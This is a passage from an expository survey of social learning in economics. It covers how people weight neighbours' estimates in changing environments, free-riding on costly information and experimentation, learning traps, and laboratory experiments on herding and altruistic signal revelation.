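θ(t + 1) = ρθ(t) + a random shock

where ρ measures how much of the old state survives. Each person wants her estimate to be as close as possible to the current state.

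Take ρ = 1, shocks of variance 1 and people who see only last period's estimates. If a person can work out last period's state with an error of variance V, that gives her an estimate of today's state with variance V + 1. When her own signal has variance σ², she gives it the weight

w = (V + 1) / (V + 1 + σ²)

She divides the remaining weight among her neighbours according to how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap. A neighbour whose estimate mainly repeats a shared error can get a negative weight. But V and the overlaps depend on everyone else's weights. In a stationary equilibrium, everyone's weights are best responses to the errors that those weights produce.

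*Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of how different kinds of signals help. Many media outlets hear from the same source and also do their own research, and a reader sees only their reports. If the outlets all give their own research the same weight, the average report mixes the truth with the source's error, and the reader cannot separate the two.

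Now suppose half the outlets give their research a weight of 0.75 and the other half a weight of 0.5. The averages of the two groups are then

0.75 × truth + 0.25 × source

0.5 × truth + 0.5 × source

Doubling the first average and subtracting the second leaves only the truth. In the full model, last period's shared estimate takes the place of the source. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that if everyone has enough neighbours with each of two signal qualities, there is an equilibrium in which they all learn last period's state almost exactly. That is the most anyone could learn from past estimates, so a planner could hardly improve on it.

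If everyone's signals are equally good, people can fall far short of this, even with very many neighbours. Suppose everyone sees everyone else in a very large population and all signals have variance 10. The expected squared errors are then:

| Weights on people's own signals | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium: everyone uses 0.21 | 2.10 |
| Best common weight a planner could impose: 0.29 | 1.86 |
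| Planner assigns 0.15 to half the people and 0.05 to the rest | 0.94 |
| Everyone knows last period's state exactly | 0.91 |

A higher common weight helps a little because it makes estimates follow recent changes more closely. Assigning two groups different weights helps much more, because comparing the groups lets people separate last period's state from older errors. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from incentives. Once last period's state is known, each person would prefer a weight of 0.09, and if everyone used it, the groups would no longer differ.

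Differences in signal quality create the same contrast without any orders. If half the people had signals of variance 20 instead of 10, their best weights would differ from everyone else's. In equilibrium, the expected squared error would be 0.95 for people with the worse signals and 0.91 for the others, so everyone would be better off than if all signals had variance 10. Dasaratha and colleagues note that improving everyone's signals can do severe harm if it makes them all alike.

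People need many neighbours to make such fine comparisons, because subtracting one group's average from another's magnifies the noise left in each. But Dasaratha and colleagues also calculated equilibria on real social networks of only several hundred people, most with 10 to 20 neighbours, and found that people still learned much better when their signals differed in quality. People also have to understand how their neighbours' errors are related. Those who simply average what they see cannot filter out old information, however varied their neighbours' signals are.

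## When information must first be acquired

So far, people have received their signals for free. When getting a signal takes money or effort, someone who can learn from others has less reason to acquire one herself. People may then gather too little information, in addition to hiding what they have by copying others.

### A state that sometimes changes

*Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) studies a very large population in which a new generation arrives every period. The state switches between H and L with a small probability λ each period. Each newcomer sees the actions of n random people from the previous generation, decides whether to buy a signal at cost c, and then acts. She earns 1 if her action matches the current state, minus c if she bought the signal.

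Suppose that each signal has accuracy 0.75 and costs 0.05, and that the state changes once in 1,000 periods on average. A person who cannot observe anyone else buys a signal and gets an expected payoff of 0.70 after its cost.

Seeing one earlier action doesn't improve on this. If that action were right more than 70 percent of the time, everyone would copy it and nobody would buy a signal. Actions would then stop responding to the state and would soon convey nothing. If it were right less than 70 percent of the time, everyone would buy, and about 75 percent of actions would be right, a contradiction. The action must therefore be right exactly 70 percent of the time, which leaves people indifferent between copying and buying. The share who buy is

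λ(2q − 1) / (c(1 − 2λ)), where q = 0.75 − c

This comes to 0.8 percent. The other 99.2 percent copy, and everyone's expected payoff is 0.70, as in autarky.

With a fixed state, seeing two actions helps because people with conflicting samples buy signals and everyone else can benefit. The first generation is right 75 percent of the time, and the next three 84, 91 and 95 percent. The *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"* (2024) proves that everyone eventually chooses correctly in this case, even though signals cost money. But if the state can change, however rarely, the payoff with two actions is still 0.70.

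To see why, suppose people who see two matching actions always copy them. Nearly everyone chooses L, and a small share x chooses H. About 2x of the next generation then see one action of each kind and buy a signal. If the state is L, a quarter of these buyers choose H, so the minority halves. If the state is H, three quarters of them do, so the minority grows by half. The state is H and L equally often, and one period of each multiplies the minority by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. In the long run the minority dies out, and everyone chooses the same action forever, whatever the state.

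Such a consensus would convey no information, so people who see matching actions must sometimes buy a signal too. They will do so only if matching actions are right at most 70 percent of the time.

The population is nevertheless nearly always in consensus. Copying the first action a person sees is nearly as good as her best strategy, because its only disadvantage is that the state may have changed since. If the second action often differed from the first, she could gain 0.20 each time by buying a signal. With λ at 0.001, the two actions can therefore differ in at most one sample in 200. The consensus is wrong about 30 percent of the time. A state lasts 1,000 periods on average, and people still choose the old action for about 300 of them. Once a noticeable minority forms, the switch takes only a few periods.

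The consensus stays wrong for so long because people with matching samples hardly ever buy. In a draft from April 2024, Lévy and colleagues show that if these people bought with probability λ, λ² or any other fixed power of λ, the consensus would almost always be right when λ is small. Nobody would then want to buy, so the equilibrium probability must be far smaller. In this example, it has about a hundred zeros after the decimal point. Such a number makes sense only in an infinite population, but the argument that people must be indifferent doesn't depend on it.

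### Why better signals can hurt

With samples of three, if a small minority makes up a share x of the population, about 3x of the next generation see a mixed sample. If only these people buy information, the minority's share is multiplied by 2.25 each period when the consensus is wrong and by 0.75 when it is right. In the long run, growth and shrinkage have to cancel, which happens if the consensus is wrong 26 percent of the time. The consensus is then reliable enough for people with unanimous samples to copy it without buying information, so the payoff is about 0.74 when changes are very rare.

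If the signals' accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.72, the same calculation, based on a formula in the supplement, gives a payoff of about 0.82. Buyers with less accurate signals disagree more often, so the minority survives longer and can grow back sooner after a change. Above an accuracy of about 0.87, the minority would die out, as it does with samples of two, and if the cost is low enough, the payoff would fall back to the accuracy of a signal minus its cost. In Levy and colleagues' numerical results for samples of three, the payoff stays below the maximum for all signal accuracies.

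The exception is when signals are both free and unbounded. The payoff then approaches 1 as changes become rarer, whatever the sample size.

### A planner who keeps a few people alert

Theorem 6 in the 2022 working paper version of *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* shows that a planner who dictates people's behavior can bring the payoff as close to 1 as desired if the state changes rarely enough. The planner decides how likely people are to acquire information after each possible sample and how they act afterwards, but can't show anyone a larger sample.

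Under the planner's strategy, someone with a unanimous sample buys a signal with a probability proportional to λ. This probability rises in equal steps as the sample becomes more mixed, and reaches 1 if the sample is evenly split. People who buy a signal follow it even if everyone they saw did the opposite, and people who don't buy one follow the majority of their sample.

In the example with samples of two, people who see matching actions buy a signal once in 750 cases, which always leaves a small minority of dissenters. When the state changes, this minority grows by about half every period and becomes a majority after 15 periods. Each change causes as many mistakes as if the whole population were wrong for 13 periods. About 1.4 percent of actions are wrong and 0.7 percent of people buy a signal, so the average payoff is 0.986. If the state changed only once in 10,000 periods, the planner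 would achieve 0.998, while the equilibrium payoff would still be 0.70.

In general, a change of consensus takes on the order of log(1/λ) periods, while a state lasts 1/λ periods on average. Lévy and colleagues prove that the planner's shortfall is at most a constant times λ(1 + log(1/λ)), which goes to zero as λ does.

Individuals would not follow this strategy. When everyone else does, two matching actions are right 98.8 percent of the time, so someone who copies them gets an expected payoff of 0.988. If she instead buys a signal when the strategy requires it, she pays 0.05 and follows a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.70. Everyone therefore prefers to copy and let others check whether the world has changed.

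Paying for people's signals would recover only a small part of this loss. With free signals of accuracy 0.75, the equilibrium payoff with samples of two is 0.75, far below 0.986. Most of the loss arises because people would accept the signal but ignore it whenever a sufficiently reliable consensus contradicted it. Lévy and colleagues leave open whether a planner could do better by designing what people see, as planners who choose disclosure policies do.

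### When everyone waits for someone else's success

People can also produce information by trying something and seeing whether it works. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) and Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005) developed the first models of such experimentation in groups. In these models, players divide their time between a familiar option and a risky one, and see how the risky one turns out for others. A player gives up the familiar option's payoff while trying the risky one, but everyone learns from the results.

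*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) studies this problem in a network. A new technology either works or doesn't. Trying it costs c per unit of time. If it works, successes arrive at random, once per unit of time on average, and each is worth x. If it doesn't work, they never arrive, so one success proves that it works. People see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts.

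Suppose that c is 1, x is 2, people discount the future at rate 0.1, and the technology works with probability 0.25. Someone who sees a success uses the technology from then on, which gives her an average profit of 1 per unit of time, worth y = 10 in total. Until then, each unit of time she spends trying without success lowers the log odds that the technology works by 1. A person alone stops when the probability falls to

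c / (x + y) = 1/12

She reaches this point after 1.30 units of time. If the technology works, she has a 27 percent chance of giving up on it before having a success.

If everyone can observe everyone else, the whole group still experiments for a total of 1.30 units of time. The person who tries longest expects to learn nothing from the others after they stop, so she faces the same decision as someone alone and stops at the same probability that the technology works. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that the group divides the effort equally, so in a group of 1,000, each person tries for 0.0013 units of time. A larger group gets its answer sooner and each member experiments less, but the group is just as likely to abandon a technology that works.

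The free-riding is even stronger in the model of Keller, Rady and Cripps, where people see one another's efforts. If one person tries longer without success, the others become more pessimistic and try less. In their symmetric equilibrium, people gradually reduce their effort as the group's belief approaches the point where everyone stops.

A planner who sets everyone's effort takes into account that a success is worth y to each of N people. The planner therefore keeps the group experimenting until the probability that the technology works falls to c/(x + Ny).

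| People who all see one another | Total effort if each acts for herself | Total effort under the planner | Chance of abandoning a working technology: each for herself | Chance under the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 3.52 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1.30 | 5.81 | 27% | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 8.11 | 27% | 0.03% |

The planner requires little effort from each person. In the group of 1,000, each person tries for 0.008 units of time instead of 0.0013. As the group grows, each person's effort approaches zero, but total effort grows without limit.

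### The line

Now suppose people stand on an endless line and each sees only the neighbour on either side. Each person tries the technology for 0.11 units of time before giving up, far longer than in the group of 1,000, because she can't count on others to find the answer for her quickly. The line has infinitely many people, so total effort is infinite and everyone eventually learns whether the technology works.

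Information spreads slowly, though. Suppose that Kata has a success and her neighbour John sees it and starts using the technology. Iris, on John's other side, learns nothing until John has a success too. If the technology works, someone who has stopped trying sees a neighbour's first success at a constant rate of 0.21. As time passes, Iris has more reason to think that Kata has had a success and John has started using the technology, but John's continued lack of success is evidence against this. These two effects cancel exactly, which keeps the rate constant. The average wait is 4.7 units of time, which lowers the payoff to people who discount the future.

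A planner can also make people on the line try for longer. The best common stopping time is 0.33, three times the equilibrium time. The table gives the expected payoff per person in each case.

| | Each acts for herself | Planner sets effort |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 people who all see one another | 1.82 | 2.49 |
| Endless line | 1.85 | 2.12 |

Someone who knew from the start whether the technology worked would expect a payoff of 2.50. When everyone sees everyone, a planner who controls only effort removes nearly all of the loss relative to this benchmark, so that loss comes from incentives. On the line, the planner removes about two fifths of the loss. A more elaborate plan might do somewhat better than a common stopping time, but under any plan, news can't move along the line until the next person has her own success.

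The line and the large group have almost the same equilibrium payoff, because people on the line learn everything but late, while the large group finds out at once but abandons a working technology more than a quarter of the time.

Networks between these two extremes do better. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that welfare rises and then falls as a network becomes denser. It is highest in large random networks where each person has many neighbours, but those neighbours make up a tiny fraction of the population. In this example, everyone's payoff in such networks approaches 2.0.

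In equilibrium, no network can give everyone more than 2.0 per unit of time, which is what trying the technology brings in at the start (0.25 × 12 − 1 = 2.0). If waiting for others' successes were worth more than that to everyone, nobody would start, and there would be no successes to wait for. A 2022 draft of *Experimentation in Networks* points out that this limit relies on people acting for themselves, and that a large group following orders could exceed it. A planner who can only decide who sees whom therefore gets at most 2.0 for the worst-off person, compared with 2.49 for one who dictates effort.

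Manso and Pourbabaee (2024), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, similarly conclude that more connections can reduce welfare because people experiment less. Some evidence from the shale gas industry is consistent with this. Fetter and colleagues, cited by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, found that stricter disclosure rules increased learning between firms but reduced innovation.

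### Consulting the wrong source

Even when people must gather information, they may gather the wrong kind. In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2018) study people who each consult one source and then estimate an unknown number, with a loss equal to the square of their error. Everyone sees all earlier findings, so nobody has to infer signals from actions. Each person picks the source that most improves her own estimate.

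Suppose researchers want to measure the effect of sleep loss on depression, and each can choose one of three studies:

- A survey measures the effect directly, with an error variance of 10.
- A laboratory test measures the effect plus an unknown bias in the instrument, with an error variance of 1.
- A calibration study measures only the bias, also with an error variance of 1.

Before any research, the effect has variance 1 and the bias has variance 24, and they are independent. For the first researcher, a laboratory test has a total error variance of 25, so the survey is better. She would learn nothing about the effect from a calibration study. She runs a survey, which provides no information about the bias, so the second researcher faces the same comparison and also runs a survey, as does every researcher after that.

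A patient planner would divide the work equally between calibration and laboratory tests. In the long run, t surveys leave an error variance of about 10/t, while t/2 studies of each of the other kinds leave about 4/t. The expected squared error after different numbers of studies is:

| Studies so far | Each researcher chooses for herself | Planner alternates calibration and laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
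| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0040 |

Only the first researcher is worse off under the plan, because her calibration study leaves her own estimate as uncertain as before. Self-interested researchers therefore don't begin with calibration, even though every later researcher would benefit.

Liang and Mu show when such traps can arise. They call a set of sources complementary if, in the long run, it is worth more than the combined value of any two parts it could be split into. Laboratory tests and calibration form such a set, since neither can determine the effect without the other. The survey forms a complementary set by itself. Let K be the number of unknowns, which here are the effect and the bias, so K is two. If every complementary set contains at least K sources, people eventually find the best set, whatever they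 believed at the start. If some complementary set has fewer than K sources, some starting beliefs lead people to use that set forever, even when a better one exists.

The number of sources matters because people who learn about all the unknowns end up judging every source correctly. The trap exists because the survey works well enough without calibration. If the instrument's bias also distorted the survey, researchers would have to learn about that bias to measure the effect at all, and would then discover how useful the laboratory tests are.

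The planner in this model can remove the whole long-run loss just by choosing which source each person consults, without adding sources or channels of communication. The trap is therefore entirely a problem of incentives. The planner may need to intervene only briefly. After one calibration study, the total error variance of a laboratory test falls from 25 to 1.96. Researchers then prefer the test to the survey and, without further direction, divide their work about equally between laboratory tests and calibration.

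Liang and Mu propose two remedies that don't require telling people what to do. A policymaker can provide enough kinds of information for free, which in this example means paying for one calibration study. The other is to reward people for estimates based on several periods of research. A researcher who could run two studies before giving her estimate would choose one calibration and one laboratory test, because they leave an error of 0.66, compared with 0.83 after two surveys.

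A trap can slow learning by any factor. If the survey's error variance were 1,000 and the bias were uncertain enough, researchers would still run only surveys, and would learn 250 times more slowly than under the plan. Because the effect never changes, their estimates would still become accurate eventually, so the absolute loss per researcher would shrink toward zero. Liang and Mu show that if the unknowns instead drift slowly over time, people in a trap can go on making large errors indefinitely.

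## Laboratory groups paid for individual or collective success

A laboratory experiment can hold people's signals fixed and change only what they earn. Most such experiments reproduce the queue. The experimenter picks one of two urns at random, and each subject privately draws a ball from it. Most balls in each urn match the urn's colour, so a draw is a signal of known accuracy. Subjects then guess the urn one after another, and everyone learns each guess.

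Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, ran this queue under three payment schemes. Under individual pay, subjects earned money for their own correct guesses, as in Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiment, the first to document cascades in a laboratory. Under majority pay, everyone's earnings depended on whether most guesses were right. Under conformity pay, subjects earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

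Paying subjects for their own correct guesses reproduced Anderson and Holt's cascades. Paying them when the majority was correct sharply reduced cascades, and paying them for conforming led to substantial ones. Subjects had the same kind of signals and saw the same guesses under each scheme, so incentives must account for a good part of the copying.

### Why majority pay brings out signals

Suppose Ann and Bob have both chosen H, Carol has an l signal, and Dan and Eve will follow their own signals. Carol's choice affects the majority only if Dan and Eve both choose L. The group would then have three l signals, including hers, and two h signals, so L would be more likely. Under majority pay she should therefore choose L, even though she currently thinks H is more likely.

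If all five people follow their own signals, and each signal is right with probability 0.75, the majority is right with probability 0.896. This is the best they could do even if all the signals were public. If each person acts for herself, the probability is 0.879. With 11 people, the two probabilities are 0.966 and 0.899.

Herding is still possible under majority pay. Ali and Kartik, in *Herding with Collective Preferences* (2012), show that herds can be an equilibrium even when people care about one another's choices. If Carol expects Dan and Eve to choose H whatever she does, her choice can't change the majority, so she loses nothing by choosing H too. Hung and Plott's subjects had to coordinate on the better equilibrium, and they largely seem to have done so.

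But majority pay changes the objective as well as the incentives. Each of the five people who follow their own signals is right only 75 percent of the time, but this doesn't reduce their pay. As in a sensor network, only the final decision counts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept a lower payoff to inform others, as a planner asks Carol to do when every individual choice matters.

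Paying subjects to conform is further from the theory, because it makes their payoffs depend directly on others' choices. A subject might copy the crowd while believing it was wrong, so cascades under this scheme provide little evidence about learning.

### Following others too little

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), a meta-analysis of 13 experiments, Weizsäcker found that even people paid individually give others' choices too little weight for their own good. He used the data to estimate which guess was more often right for each combination of earlier guesses and private signal, so he didn't have to assume that the earlier subjects behaved rationally.

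Subjects usually followed their own signals when the data showed this was the better choice, but when going against them was better, they earned only 53 percent of the possible payoffs, slightly more than they would have earned at random. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that this way of estimating payoffs can make correct choices look like mistakes. With more data and a modified method, they later found the same tendency, but milder.

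This reluctance can help the group in the same way as the planner's order to Carol. But in the running example, that order helps the group overall only in queues of nine or more people, and about two thirds of the observations in Weizsäcker's data come from queues of at most six. Those queues may be too short for the group to recover what the dissenters lose.

People sometimes follow others too much. In Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), four subjects guessed in each period, after seeing the guesses from earlier periods. The first four guesses influence each of the next four, so a rational person would go against some earlier guesses to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Subjects rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring the earlier guesses.

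In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck found cascades that should not happen in equilibrium. Their subjects saw how many people had invested before them, but didn't know how many had declined or their own place in the queue. Some ignored their signals and declined to invest.

### Generosity or overconfidence

People might favour their own signals because they overrate them, because they underrate other people's choices, or because they want to help those who choose after them. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) separates the wish to help from the two kinds of error by using two queues side by side.

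Each session had seven subjects in an observed queue and eight in an unobserved one. Everyone saw the earlier guesses from the observed queue and none from the unobserved queue, so only subjects in the observed queue could help others. In the part of the session used to compare the queues, all signals had accuracy 2/3, and a right guess earned one euro. Both queues faced the same inference problem, so overconfidence or a low opinion of others should have affected them equally.

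Helping cost little in this experiment. The state was either blue or orange, and blue had a 55 percent chance before anyone received a signal. Suppose the first person guesses blue and the second has an orange signal. The two signals cancel, so blue still has a 55 percent chance of being right, and guessing orange costs the second person 10 cents on average.

If she guesses blue, selfish people behind her will all do the same. If she guesses orange and they infer her signal from this, they will be right at least two thirds of the time instead of 55 percent. That is worth about 12 cents to each of the 11 people behind her, five in the observed queue and six in the other. She should therefore guess orange even if she values a euro for someone else only a tenth as much as a euro for herself.

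When the data favoured going against their own signal, subjects did so less often if others could see them. The rate was 76 percent in the unobserved queue and 65 percent in the observed queue during the same part of the session. In the observed queue, it then fell to 54 and 47 percent in the two later parts.

People in the observed queue held back from following the crowd mainly when doing so would have gained them little. In the last part, when the crowd was right 50 to 60 percent of the time, they went against their own signals 58 percentage points less often than the unobserved subjects. When the crowd was more reliable, the gap was 21 points.

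The last two people in the observed queue herded at least as much as unobserved subjects in the same positions. In the published version, *Altruistic observational learning* (2020), March and Ziegelmeyer report that guesses reveal less when fewer people can benefit from them. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it does not depend on how many people are still to come.

Unobserved subjects still relied slightly too much on their own signals. The average subject went against her signal more often than not only when doing so was right at least 55 percent of the time, rather than 50. In a second experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer made it easier to learn how others behaved by showing everyone the signals behind the public guesses after each round of play. The threshold for unobserved subjects was then 53 percent, so misreading others' behaviour probably explains only part of this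 small bias.

The design is less good at separating generosity from reciprocity. Subjects kept their roles for the whole session and played the game many times with the same people, so someone might have revealed her signal hoping that others would later do the same for her. March and Ziegelmeyer think subjects revealed more as the session went on because they learned how little they gave up by helping, but growing reciprocity would produce the same pattern.

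### Better information, similar earnings

The observed queue's guesses became more informative over the session. The table gives the estimated chance that the crowd was right when one colour led by at least three guesses and a subject's own signal pointed to the other colour.

| Part of the session | First experiment | Second experiment, with signals shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 58% | 60% |
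| Third | 62% | 64% |
| Fourth | 67% | 74% |

In the standard equilibrium, the crowd would be right 57 percent of the time in these cases. A crowd whose guesses revealed two signals would be right 67 percent of the time, and one whose guesses revealed three, 80 percent. By the end, the subjects were passing on more information than selfish, fully rational people would have.

Their earnings hardly changed. In the second part of the first experiment, both queues guessed right 67 percent of the time. The observed queue guessed right 69 percent of the time in the later parts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

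March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that altruism raised earnings, based on their finding that observed subjects were right 3.8 percentage points more often than unobserved ones after adjusting for the difficulty of each situation. They attribute this gap partly to observed subjects making fewer mistakes when their signals agreed with the crowd. Raw earnings only weakly support a benefit to the group, but such a benefit has little time to build up in a queue of seven.

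Older experiments with longer queues show a similar pattern. March and Ziegelmeyer found that in queues of at most six, going against her own signal had to be right at least 59 percent of the time before the average subject did it more often than not. In longer queues, the threshold was 66 percent. People might demand stronger evidence when more successors could benefit, but the shorter and longer queues came from separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.

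Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and McKelvey (2007) rejected altruism as an explanation because their estimates of how much people overweight their own signals did not differ significantly between early and late positions, or between queues of 20 and 40. March and Ziegelmeyer reply that such estimates depend heavily on the assumed model of behaviour. Their comparison of the two queues avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence that concern for others matters.

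### Twenty rounds with the same group

In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) studied repeated decisions by 606 subjects. In each of a game's 20 rounds, subjects guessed the colour of an urn and then received a new signal that was correct 60% of the time. At the end of the session, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid $20 for a right guess and $5 for a wrong one.

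Some subjects saw only their own signals. Others also saw the group's guesses, the group's signals or both. The table shows how often rational, myopic people would guess right under these conditions.

| Round | Own signals only | Also guesses, group of 4 | Also guesses, group of 8 | All signals, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 68% | 73% | 79% |
| 10 | 73% | 79% | 84% | 96% |
| 20 | 81% | 86% | 90% | over 99% |

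Subjects in groups of eight who saw others' guesses but not their signals were right more often than isolated subjects, by about 5 percentage points in the early rounds and 10 in the later ones. By round 13, they were right more often than isolated subjects were in round 20. Subjects who saw everyone's signals did better still.

Group size made no detectable difference when subjects saw only guesses. When they also saw all the signals, groups of eight were right about 10 percentage points more often than groups of four. Agranov and colleagues compare this with the limit that Harel and colleagues derived for large groups, but they call the comparison loose because the limit applies only in the long run.

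The subjects didn't benefit from being in groups of eight rather than four, probably because they couldn't make good use of the extra guesses. This result doesn't confirm the theory, because rational people should score 4 or 5 points more in the larger groups within these 20 rounds.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found even less benefit in pairs. They varied whether both people, one person or neither could see the other's guesses, and the average quality of the guesses did not differ significantly. In theory, a person should learn fastest if she can see the guesses of a partner who can't see hers, but two people may offer too little extra information for such a difference to show up.

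### Mistakes with public signals

Even subjects who saw every signal fell well short of what the signals allowed. After the first round, they only had to report the more common colour among eight signals, and about 84 percent did so. The gap between a real group and the public-signal benchmark therefore includes losses from people processing their information badly, as well as losses from selfishness and lack of information.

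Other people's guesses reduced this loss, although they contained no new information. Subjects who saw both signals and guesses answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than those who saw only signals. When the numbers of red and green signals were close, the share who chose the more common colour rose from 73 to 79 percent. When one colour was much more common, subjects mostly ignored others' guesses.

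Copying can therefore help real people in a way the theory leaves out, because those who miscount can benefit from those who don't. The subjects who saw only signals all took part online, while half the sessions in which subjects saw both signals and guesses took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory versions of those sessions, so the setting is unlikely to explain the result.

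Twenty rounds are too few to measure a long-run learning rate. With signals of accuracy 0.6, the chance of a mistake halves only about once every 34 rounds at the autarky rate. A longer experiment might not help, because some subjects choose wrongly even when the evidence is strong. If people slip with some fixed probability, however small, their learning rate is zero by the theorists' definition. Groups of eight in which everyone sees everyone also provide little evidence about large, sparse networks.

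### Paying only for the last guess

Agranov and colleagues paid every subject for her own accuracy, so their experiment does not show how much of the loss in repeated decisions comes from incentives. Paying only for the guess in the last round, a scheme they mention, could help answer this. Early mistakes would then not reduce anyone's pay, so subjects who saw only others' guesses could use their own early guesses to announce their latest signals.

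If all eight did so, each would know 145 signals by round 20: 19 of her own and 18 from each of the others. She could then guess right more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for rational people who try to be right in every round. Even selfish people would be willing to follow this plan, since nobody could gain from a right guess before the end.

Agranov and colleagues chose not to use this scheme because it could lead to many kinds of behaviour. A subject might, for example, save effort by guessing red in every round until the last. To share information through their free guesses, real groups would have to solve the same kind of coordination problem that Hung and Plott's subjects faced under majority pay.
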